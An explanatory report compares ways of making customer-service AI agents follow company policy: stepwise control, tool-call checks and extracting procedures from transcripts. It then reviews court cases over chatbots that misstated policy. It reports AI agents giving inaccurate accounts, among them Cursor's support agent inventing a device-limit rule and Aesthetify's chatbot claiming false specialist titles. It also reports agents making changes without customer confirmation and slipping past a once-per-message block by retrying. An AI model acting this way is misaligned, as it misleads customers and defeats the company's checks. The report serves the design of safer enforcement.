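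Suppose the membership system fails while the agent is serving Ana. Without a result, the software stays at that step. The agent can try again or tell Ana about the problem, but it can't refund her because it doesn't have the refund tool at that step. An agent with every tool available could guess her level or skip the look-up. The shop still has to decide how many times the agent should retry and who takes over if the retries fail.

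### One long prompt against step-by-step control

Balaji and colleagues compared the two approaches in JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations with an online shop, a lender and a telecom company. One agent got the entire procedure and all the tools in a single prompt, while the other got one step at a time. Scores run from 0 to 1, and any wrong sequence of tool calls scores 0. In the table, each arrow goes from the single-prompt score to the score with step-by-step control.

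| Model | Complete information, working tools | A tool fails | The customer lacks a detail | Average of the three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 | 0.564 → 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 | 0.437 → 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 | 0.253 → 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 | 0.252 → 0.330 |

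Step-by-step control improved GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only in conversations where a tool failed or a detail was missing. When nothing went wrong, each did as well with a single prompt. The improvement was large enough that GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step control beat the bigger GPT-4o with a single prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved in both kinds of conversation, while Llama 3.3 gained little in either.

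In one conversation, a server error prevented the agent from verifying the customer, who then asked about outages in the area. GPT-4o with the single prompt looked up the outage anyway. GPT-4o-mini under step-by-step control couldn't, because it had not received the outage lookup tool. A telecommunications company might not mind telling an unverified caller about an outage, but a lender would not want an agent to treat its risk assessment the same way.

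Much of the gain therefore comes from the design, since an agent can't make a call out of order if it doesn't have the tool for it. The design does less to prevent wrong values. One loan applicant gave a credit score of 720, but both kinds of agent reported 700, the example value in the tool's description.

### Does the advantage last with newer models?

The models in JourneyBench date from 2024. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and got the opposite result. The comparison used 200 simulated conversations for each approach on each procedure. To enforce the steps, LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, gave the model one step at a time. A conversation failed if a language-model judge gave it 3 or less out of 5 for completing the procedure.

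| Procedure | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt | Failures with one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom technical support (14 steps) | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 5% | 17% |

The judge was also a Claude model, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade every conversation again. Its grades favoured the single prompt in 11 of 15 comparisons, with no significant difference in the other four.

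In the LangGraph system, the model read the conversation and chose the branch, whereas Balaji and colleagues' software in JourneyBench chose the next step by checking tool results against written conditions. The LangGraph model's mistakes carried forward, so an agent that misclassified an insurance claim at the start went on to ask the wrong questions and reach the wrong decision about coverage. The LangGraph agents also had no tools, so the system couldn't protect anyone by withholding them.

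Some of the failures may not have been the agent's fault. In the Zoom example from Dennis and colleagues, both agents suggested checking whether the browser could use the microphone. One simulated customer found that it couldn't and fixed the problem. The other replied that the browser already had permission, so the same advice failed.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) did find an advantage with a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, but its method let the agent see the whole procedure. The method adds a second model that tracks each of the customer's requests on a graph of the policy. Before the agent replies, this tracker sends it the required step that is still missing. If the agent tries to change the database too early, the software blocks the call, but only once per customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call can get through.

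On τ²-bench, the share of telecommunications tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. The airline score rose from 46% to 62%, and the retail score hardly changed, from 60% to 61%. The larger gain in telecommunications fits its policy, where 54% of the requirements have to happen in a set order, compared with about 4% or 5% in the airline and retail policies. Kang and colleagues also checked the order of events in 160 telecommunications conversations per system. The share with both the right outcome and every required step in order rose from 17.5% to 56.2%.

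They removed parts of the system to find out what made the difference. The table again shows the share of tasks completed in all four attempts. It covers 50 airline tasks and a smaller set of 40 for each of the other companies.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Airline | Retail | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph or tracker | 46% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Graph in its own prompt | 48% | 35% | 32.5% |
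| Tracker using the policy text | 52% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Tracker using the graph | 62% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Rewriting the document as a graph and giving it to the agent did little for two companies and made results much worse for the third. The graph helped when something outside the agent tracked where the agent was in it. This setup costs about $0.40 per conversation, more than the agents cost in Dennis and colleagues' experiment.

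Neither study tested what happens when tools fail, the situation in which step-by-step control had helped GPT-4o most. But for a capable model, the results favour showing the model the whole procedure and adding a tracker, at least when the order of steps matters.

### Checking an action before it happens

A company can also let the agent choose its own steps and check only its tool calls. At the clothing shop, software would run the refund formula whenever the agent tried to issue a refund, and would block the call if the purchase had not passed validation. The agent would then receive an explanation and could try something else.

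*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, a system that generates such checks automatically. A language model matches each policy rule to the tools it restricts and writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests. It then turns the examples into tests and rewrites the checking code until the code passes them or the attempts run out.

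On 22 τ-bench airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, turning the policy into enforced steps raised pass^1 from 45.0% to 68.5% and pass^10 from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before every action raised pass^10 to at most 27.3%, so reminders alone don't explain the gain.

Such checks help most on tasks with forbidden requests. When Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard's released checks with GPT-5.4 on all 50 airline tasks, success on forbidden requests rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, but success on permitted changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. Zwerdling and colleagues had already found that their generated code failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. A shop with such checks would pay fewer improper refunds but might also turn away customers like Carla.

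*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) restricts what the language model can write. Engineers prepare a list of conditions, such as "the customer has confirmed", with code to test each one. The model only connects policy sentences to these conditions and to tools. Each resulting rule blocks a tool either while a condition is true or until it becomes true. The checks use tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't unlock a refund by claiming that the customer agreed to it. Each check takes a few millionths of a second.

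Yu and colleagues tested these rules with Gemma 4 26B, a small model. The share of its database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Many of the original violations were changes that the agent made without a new confirmation from the customer. If one confirmation can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the rules drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer.

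The airline agent also made only a third as many changes as before, yet its pass^4 rose from 21.2% to 34.4%. When the agent was blocked, it could often find a permitted way to finish the task. Retail success did not change significantly.

Stronger models have less to gain from enforced steps. *Think Before You Act*, a 2026 paper from a team that includes IBM researchers, combines code checks with yes-or-no questions that a separate model answers about the conversation. On the airline's 50 tasks, the share that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in all three attempts went from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share went from 68% to 66%, differences of two tasks and one. The older GPT-4.1's share rose from 36% to 46%.

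The telecommunications results look much better, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising from 39.5% to 80.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. Here the system also checked whether the agent was transferring customers to staff too early. Before each transfer, the second model went through a list of troubleshooting steps and sent the agent back if a required one hadn't been completed.

These gains are uncertain for two reasons. The telecommunications gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. Claude Opus 4.6 also started from an unusually low score, succeeding in 59.4% of single attempts without the checks, compared with 99.3% on the public leaderboard. The checks raised its score to 93.6%, but they may partly have made up for a test set-up that held the model back.

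A policy check also can't catch every wrong action. Of 101 incorrect database changes the researchers examined, 42 broke none of the compiled rules, which cover the policy but not what the customer asked for. If Ana returned a jacket and the agent refunded a coat she had bought the same week, the refund could still meet every condition in the policy.

### When the customer leaves the expected path

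Fixed steps work badly when a customer changes their mind or asks an unrelated question. Balaji and colleagues' system can handle a correction within a step. For example, when one loan applicant changed "salaried" to "self-employed", the agent collected the income details again. But their graphs contain no loops, so a customer can't go back to correct an earlier step unless the designers add a route.

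*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes a more flexible design from the Indian online retailer Flipkart. Staff write the procedure as indented text, with lines such as "if its blocked: check block reason". A language model reads this text and a record of every action so far and its result, then chooses the next step. Other models write the questions, interpret the answers and fill in the tool calls.

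The record lets the agent recover from different failures differently. The agent asked again when a seller gave an invalid product listing ID, and retried the look-up when the look-up itself failed. If it repeats any action more than twice, the software ends the procedure with a polite message. Sellers often asked where to find their listing ID, so the agent can search the company's help documents, answer the question and return to the step it had left.

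Kulkarni tested three procedures in 220 synthetic sessions with 1,221 steps. GPT-4o-mini chose the right next step 97.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini therefore chose about 27 wrong steps, so at most about 27 sessions (12%) contained a mistake. The study did not compare the design with a single long prompt. The written order guides the agent, but the agent can still depart from it because a model chooses each step.

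### Errors in turning prose into rules

Someone who turns a document into code has to settle questions the document leaves open. Nandi and colleagues cite a real patient-registration procedure that tells staff to verify insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to verify it or why to do so twice. A programmer would have to ask experienced staff, who may know the answers.

Language models make their own mistakes when they turn a policy into enforced rules. Yu and colleagues' model proposed 79 rules for the airline, of which 37% were defective, and 53 for the retailer, of which 13% were defective. The retailer's policy, for example, requires the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two used to identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first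 step. Another rule would have required the airline's customers to approve a look-up of their own flight status.

Software can find such errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not have worked. A larger model made similar mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

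A rule can also run exactly as written but misstate the policy. A telecommunications policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A company can test rules against its own transcripts this way even if it never trains an agent on them.

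Replaying conversations did not reveal a subtler error. The airline forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but allows cabin upgrades. The same tool makes both changes, and the compiled rule blocked it for every basic economy ticket, so it also blocked permitted upgrades. The rules the researchers had written by hand contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it either.

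The model didn't turn other rules into code at all. It extracted rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retailer's 12. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 came under two clauses the model had missed, one of them about where to send a refund. Checks on tool calls also don't control what the agent tells the customer.

### What vendors promise and what upkeep involves

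Vendors of customer-service agents say they have made this translation easy. According to Decagon's *Agent Operating Procedures* (2025), a company's customer-service team writes procedures in ordinary language, and the system compiles them into workflows in which code controls critical actions such as refunds and identity checks. Decagon says a first implementation takes three to six weeks and later changes take days. It recommends starting with frequent procedures that have clear rules, and leaving emotional conversations and complex negotiations to staff.

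Decagon also claims that its clients typically handle 70% to 80% of requests without staff, but this figure doesn't measure whether the agent follows the procedure. Observe.AI, where Balaji and colleagues work, says its step-by-step agents handle more than 6,000 calls a day. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a feature that uses ToolGuard to generate checks from policies written in ordinary language, so companies can now try this method without building it themselves.

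If the agent also has the policy in its prompt, a rule has to be changed there and in the code at the same time. Suppose the clothing shop cut the guest window from 30 days to 14 by editing only the number in the code. The agent could then promise a guest a refund after 20 days, and the software would block it.

Regenerating the rules from the edited document could change rules that the edit wasn't meant to affect. When Yu and colleagues ran their extraction a second time on the same policies, they got 8 airline rules instead of 10 and 4 retail rules instead of 5. The shop should therefore compare the new rules with the old ones, find out why any other rule changed, and test the new version on past conversations before customers use it.

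## What can be done when the procedure was never written down?

An agent can read a policy only if somebody has written it down. At the clothing shop, staff might all check the membership level before a refund even though no document tells them to. The shop might have a handbook that gives guests 30 days to return items, while staff have accepted returns after 45 days ever since a busy Christmas. Or only two experienced staff might know that the window starts at delivery when an order arrives late.

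*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation. It splits the policies of the τ-bench companies into 3,328 separate facts and scatters them across artificial transcripts, emails, chat logs, flowcharts and recordings. In the imaginary bank's chat log, a staff member asks why the system refuses to credit the same account twice. One colleague blames a software release. Another is sure that the tool resets overnight and advises telling the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow. The real rule, which appears much later in the thread, allows one credit per account per conversation, followed by a 14-day wait. An agent that learned from the second colleague would wrongly tell customers to expect their money the next day.

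### From conversations to a written workflow

Choubey and colleagues tested whether a language model could recover a company's procedures from its conversations alone. They used the 21 most complex kinds of request in the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* and could check the results against the true procedures.

The method starts by choosing which conversations to read. A small model summarises each one as the customer's request, the details that came up and the steps the staff member took. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, finds the average for each kind of request, and keeps the most typical conversations, which are those closest to the average. This is meant to filter out conversations in which staff muddled the procedure, since those should look unusual.

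Reading all the conversations produced worse workflows than reading a selection. GPT-4o did best with 75 conversations per kind of request. Choubey and colleagues got consistently worse results when they picked conversations that differed as much as possible, because this brought in more staff errors, even though such a selection might catch more rare branches.

A language model then writes a dialogue about the selected conversations between a "Guide", which asks about conditions and decisions, and an "Implementer", which answers from the conversations. For example, when the Guide asks how membership affects a return, the Implementer lists the return window for each membership level. Without this dialogue, models tended to write vague instructions, such as checking the purchase date without stating any time limits. Finally, the model writes the workflow from the conversations and the dialogue.

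To test a workflow, Choubey and colleagues split the true procedure into all its possible paths. A complaint about a bill for something the customer never bought has ten paths, depending on the membership level, whether the company made an error, and whether the customer gives a name or an account ID. For each path, one model plays the customer and another plays an agent following the extracted workflow. A final check compares the outcome with the correct one. If the workflow accepts only an account ID, half of the ten paths fail and it scores 50%. Macro accuracy is the average of these scores over all kinds of request, so a procedure with 26 paths counts the same as one with six.

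### How good the extracted workflows were

The table gives macro accuracy when each model wrote the workflow directly and when it first wrote the questions and answers.

| Model | Human chats, direct | Human chats, with questions | Synthetic chats, direct | Synthetic chats, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 58.6% | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8% | 48.1% | 74.7% | 84.0% |
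| Claude 3 Opus | 45.2% | 52.4% | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 56.3% | 51.2% | 88.4% |
| Average | 45.1% | 53.8% | 71.6% | 87.2% |

The questions added 8.73 percentage points on the human chats and 15.59 on the synthetic ones. Choubey and colleagues report the average improvement, 12.16, in their abstract. An agent with the true workflow scored 96.9%, so most failures came from the extracted text, not from the agent following it. On the human chats, that text still led to the wrong outcome on almost half of the paths. o3-mini had the best result there, 61.2%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may extract better workflows.

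Choubey and colleagues made the synthetic chats to test whether the low scores came from the models or from the conversations. In 28.6% of the human chats they checked, staff broke at least one step of the procedure. A language model wrote the synthetic chats, which were meant to follow the true workflow, and only 2.7% of them contained a broken step. The models scored much higher on these chats, which suggests that they could extract a procedure fairly well from clean examples. But staff errors may not explain the whole gap, because the synthetic set also covered every path through the workflow, and the human chats may not have.

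The models made some of the same mistakes with both sets of chats. They assumed that the agent could look up an order's shipping status, when the procedure was to ask the customer. That assumption came from the models' general knowledge, since neither set of chats supported it. They also treated options as requirements, for example by asking for a full name when an account ID was enough, and they asked for the membership level even when the company had made an error and the answer didn't matter.

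Small differences in wording can change a decision. In Choubey and colleagues' published examples, one answer about late returns has the agent check for the receipt *and* the packaging, while an extracted workflow has it check for the receipt *or* the packaging. Ben, who kept the receipt but threw away the box, would get his money back from the clothing shop only under the second version.

A company that has never written its procedure down can't repeat this test, because the list of paths and correct outcomes comes from the true workflow. It could test the extracted procedure on old conversations, but that would compare the agent with the same staff whose habits the agent copied. Someone who knows the policy has to supply the correct outcomes.

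### Larger collections of transcripts and tickets

Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, extracted procedures from about 350,000 real transcripts at the communications company Dialpad. A language model listed the actions staff took in each call, software sorted similar lists into 858 groups, and the model wrote one workflow per group. In a second pass, a model corrected or removed workflows with contradictions, missing steps or compliance errors, such as failing to verify the customer's identity, leaving 130 workflows. Domain experts approved 80 of those.

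They were building a benchmark and could be selective, so the other 778 were not necessarily wrong. Still, the experts rejected 50 procedures that a model had already checked. The automatic corrections also need review. If staff never verified identities and a model adds that step, the procedure may be better, but it no longer describes what staff do.

Other systems discard unsuitable records before extracting anything. *SiriusHelper* (2026), an assistant for users of big-data platforms, drops tickets that are unresolved, describe an intermittent problem, or ended in a temporary workaround, which could otherwise become a permanent instruction. *SkillForge* (2026), which covers technical support for cloud computing, counts how often staff used each internal tool and leaves out those below a threshold. This removes obsolete tools, but also tools that staff need only for uncommon problems.

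Knowing which conversations ended well also helps. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, had a model write workflows from an agent's own past attempts at enterprise support tasks. Without a workflow, the agent passed 48.9% of the tasks. Workflows written from a mixture of labelled successes and failures raised this by 3.8 percentage points. When the researchers hid the labels on the same attempts, the gain was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. A company may not have such labels for its transcripts.

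### Extracted text or fine-tuning on the same records?

A company with only transcripts could either extract a written procedure from them for the agent to read, or fine-tune the agent on them directly. A fair comparison would give both methods the same customer-service conversations and test them on the same requests, including rare and changed ones, but nobody appears to have published one.

The closest experiment is in *D-Skill* (2026), which tested spreadsheet tasks and simulated household chores. It used recordings of a stronger model at work either to write a document for a smaller model or to fine-tune the smaller model. After one pass through the recordings, the document gave much better results than fine-tuning. It remained competitive when fine-tuning made up to five passes.

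*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) found a larger difference on 749 software tasks. A model solved 5.3% of them unaided, 76.4% with relevant past experience in its context, and 8.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on that experience. A training method designed to build the benefit into the model's weights reached 51.4%. However, the experience was specific to each task, so it gave the model more help than a general refund procedure would.

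In the Purdue help-desk study, Barezi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with searching the same tickets. The search returned old answers rather than a procedure extracted from them, so the result doesn't settle the question either.

### What extraction leaves for a reviewer

The clearest advantage of extracted text is that the shop can read and correct it. If the workflow accepts the receipt or the packaging but the shop requires both, a manager can change "or" to "and".

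Extraction can't recover a branch the transcripts don't contain, and selecting typical conversations makes such gaps more likely. Suppose one refund chat in 200 involves a customer like Carla. A random selection of 75 chats has a 69% chance of including none, and a selection of the most typical ones would probably do worse. But a reviewer can notice a gap in the written procedure. If it lists refund windows for guests, bronze members and silver members, anyone who knows the shop has gold members will ask about theirs.

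Extraction also cannot correct an error that staff make in most chats. If they skip the purchase check in three-fifths of refund chats, the typical chat leaves it out, and the shop ends up with an official-looking procedure for refunding people who may never have bought anything. A reviewer can easily miss the missing check because every sentence may look reasonable. It is safer to list the required checks before reading the extracted workflow and then look for each one.

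If the shop also has a handbook, it can compare the handbook with the extracted workflow. Suppose the handbook allows guests refunds for 30 days and the workflow allows them for 45. Staff may be ignoring the rule, they may know about a change that was never added to the handbook, or a manager may have allowed an exception for one season. The refunds look the same in all three cases, so counting them shows only how common the practice is. Whoever is responsible for the policy should decide which limit applies. Until then, the agent can refund guests within 30 days and pass requests between 30 and 45 days to staff.

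### Asking the people who know

Experienced staff can't always explain what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with mathematics tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. GPT-4o read conversations containing expert and novice replies to pupils' mistakes and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novices who received these steps wrote better replies than novices who received steps from interviews with experts. The extracted steps mainly captured how experts communicated, so the result is encouraging for skills such as calming an angry customer but less relevant to exceptions whose reasons never appear in the chat.

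Someone has to ask employees about such exceptions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that interviews employees to document a company's data tables. It starts with junior employees to avoid burdening their superiors. Junior staff could describe how the clothing shop handles refunds in practice, but they may not have the authority to decide what to do when that practice conflicts with the handbook.

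In *τ^τ-Bench*, coding agents had to build customer-service agents from the scattered records, and in some tasks a simulated client had facts that were not in any record. The finished agents scored an average of 0.16 out of 1 when the coding agent asked the client nothing, and 0.50 when it asked four or more questions. The builds differed in other ways, so the questions may not account for the whole difference, but some omissions were plainly avoidable. One coding agent searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum deposit and then gave up, although the client would have given it the figure, $2,500, if asked.

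Another coding agent asked the client about only two details, though the client knew 19 facts. The retail agent it built passed all ten tests that the coding agent had written, but scored only 59.7% on the hidden tests, compared with 85.8% for an agent built by an expert who knew the true rules. The ten tests did not cover the branches of the procedure that the retail agent was missing.

The clothing shop could search its transcripts for pairs of similar requests that staff decided differently, such as Ben's and Carla's, and ask an experienced staff member why one customer got a refund and the other didn't. That question is easier to answer than a request to list every exception, and the answer can go into the written procedure once a manager approves it.

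## What has happened when deployed agents misstated company policy?

Courts in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for false statements their chatbots made to customers. It is hard to tell from these cases which design leads to wrong answers, because companies seldom disclose how their agents got the policy.

### A refund Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved customers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply also linked to the airline's page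 on bereavement travel, but under the policy on that page, customers could not claim the fare after completing their trip.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Nearly three months later, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply had linked to the right page. Moffatt and the airline couldn't agree on a refund.

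Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. In his view, customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

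The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so an employee may have written the reply. The case therefore isn't evidence for or against either way of giving an agent its policy.

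### A login rule that Cursor did not have

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI. In April 2025, some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company and got a reply from "Sam". According to eWeek, Sam wrote that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Fortune reports that Sam also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

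Sam was an AI agent, and the policy it described did not exist. The user did not suspect that Sam was an AI, according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), and other users who read about the reply on Reddit took it as official. Many of them relied on working from several machines, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote "We have no such policy" on Reddit.

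Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a rule that the airline had published. Cursor's support agent, Sam, made up a limit on the number of devices per subscription. Many software subscriptions do have such a limit, so it is an easy rule for a model to guess. Cursor had no rule on the subject, so even a perfect search of its documents would have found nothing to support the answer. Sam should have said that it found no such rule and passed the question to staff.

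Cursor doesn't appear to have disclosed whether Sam searched help pages, was trained on old support emails, or both. Either kind of agent could have made this mistake. The incident shows how widely one wrong reply can spread, since most of the people it angered had never written to Sam.

### A clinic's invented specialists

In Germany, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought a case against the beauty-treatment company Aesthetify over its chatbot's answers. The judgment is available from the association. Aesthetify's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, the chatbot answered yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "aesthetic medicine", and to a third question it answered "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had completed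 any specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist in Germany.

The false answers were about the doctors' qualifications, which an agent would normally look up in the same company documents as refunds and procedures. Aesthetify told the court that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's website text and frequently asked questions, stored in a vector database, the kind of collection that embedding search uses. Both sides agreed that this material contained nothing false about the directors.

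If Aesthetify's account is right, a chatbot with accurate documents still gave three wrong answers in a row. But the association did not accept that account, and the court did not need to decide whether it was true. The website had advertised other doctors at the company as specialists, so the chatbot may have attached their titles to the directors. Aesthetify said nobody could establish whether the cause was the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination.

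After the association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it changed. A new prompt instruction required a neutral answer to any question containing "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter removed that word from the chatbot's replies. The fix was quick, but such a filter can also block true statements about doctors who are specialists, and it won't catch a false claim that uses different words.

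On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. The judges took the ease of the repair as proof that Aesthetify had controlled the chatbot all along. They also found that a careful company would have expected customers to ask about specialist titles and prevented false answers before launch. Aesthetify argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company would be unlikely to install a chatbot if its customers distrusted them.

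The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the judges had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

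Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that liability depends on whether the company is responsible for the system and has enough influence over it. A company that trained its refund rules into a model's weights might need weeks to correct a rule, but that delay probably wouldn't excuse it from liability. The Hamm judges pointed out that Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its website.

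### When a chatbot's promise does not bind

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a general AI app, finding the provider not liable. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked the app about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the app offered compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The offer was 100,000 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, and Liang sued for 9,999 yuan.

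The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system can't make legally binding declarations by itself and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for the company. Neither side appealed. Gowling WLG reports that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault and are fairly lenient about accuracy.

A shop would have difficulty relying on this ruling, because the app answered questions about somebody else's campus, while the shop's agent explains the shop's own refunds on its own website. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes a related argument under the US doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind a company to a representative's promises if the company's conduct leads a reasonable customer to think the representative is authorized to make them. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service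 role could create that impression.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision like the Canadian and German ones as of June. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported South African case either (*An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, 2026), but they expect courts there to follow similar reasoning. Under California's AB 316, a 2025 law, a company sued over harm from an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, the company can still present evidence about causation and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

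### A required step that old transcripts don't contain

Another California law, AB 1609, will add a step to many companies' procedures. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), companies must let customers who need help ask for a person during business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day.

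The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, but only for customers whose account address is in California. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts hospitals' health-care communications, consumer reporting agencies, some regulated utility services and lines meant only for other businesses. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't give customers a right to sue.

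If the clothing shop is large enough for the law to apply, its transcripts would be a poor source for learning the new step, because the customers in them were already talking to a person. The closest examples would be customers who asked for a manager, but staff may have tried to settle those complaints themselves first. An agent that learned to do the same would delay customers who now have a right to request a person.

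A written policy can cause the same problem if nobody updates it. If the shop's prompt allowed transfers only as a last resort, as τ-bench's policies do, the agent could follow that instruction correctly and refuse to transfer a Californian who had asked to leave the chat. The shop would have to change that instruction and add the new rule.

The model has to recognise the request, which a customer can phrase in many ways, but ordinary code can enforce the rest of the new step by checking the business hours, starting the timer and offering an appointment if no one is free. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer-service software, are building such transfers into their AI products.

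AB 1609 accepts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" as a good-faith effort if a company designed them to achieve compliance, so the shop would want to be able to prove that it had some. The obvious evidence would be a log of when each customer asked for a person and when one answered, though the bill doesn't require companies to keep records. CalChamber (2026), leading a coalition of business opponents, complained that an earlier version didn't make clear how the state's Attorney General would measure or audit good faith.

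### What an investigator can find out afterwards

Suppose the clothing shop cuts its refund window for guests from 30 days to 14 on 1 March. On 3 March, the agent tells a guest that she has 30 days. She returns her boots 20 days after buying them, without a receipt, and staff refuse to refund her. The shop needs to know why the agent gave her the old number, and the evidence for that depends on where the rule was stored.

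| Where the rule was | What the shop can keep | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The exact policy text the agent had in that conversation | Whether the agent followed the text |
| In a searchable collection | The agent's queries, the passages it retrieved and the version of each document | Whether the agent used a passage it had retrieved |
| In enforced steps | The version of the code, the facts it received and its result | Whether the model supplied the right facts, and whether it described the result correctly |
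| In the weights | The training data, the version of the model and its test results | What rule the model had learned, and from which examples |

If the agent read its policy, the shop might be able to settle the question quickly from the log. A prompt that still contained "30 days" on 3 March would mean somebody failed to release the new text. If the agent retrieved an old help page, the shop would know which page to remove. But the shop has this evidence only if it saved the text with the conversation. If it just overwrote the policy file, it may not be able to prove which version the agent had.

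When the log contains the correct rule, the investigation is harder, because the agent had the text but may not have acted on it. A link or citation in the reply doesn't prove that it did. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by a Munich court on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had connected two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources themselves.

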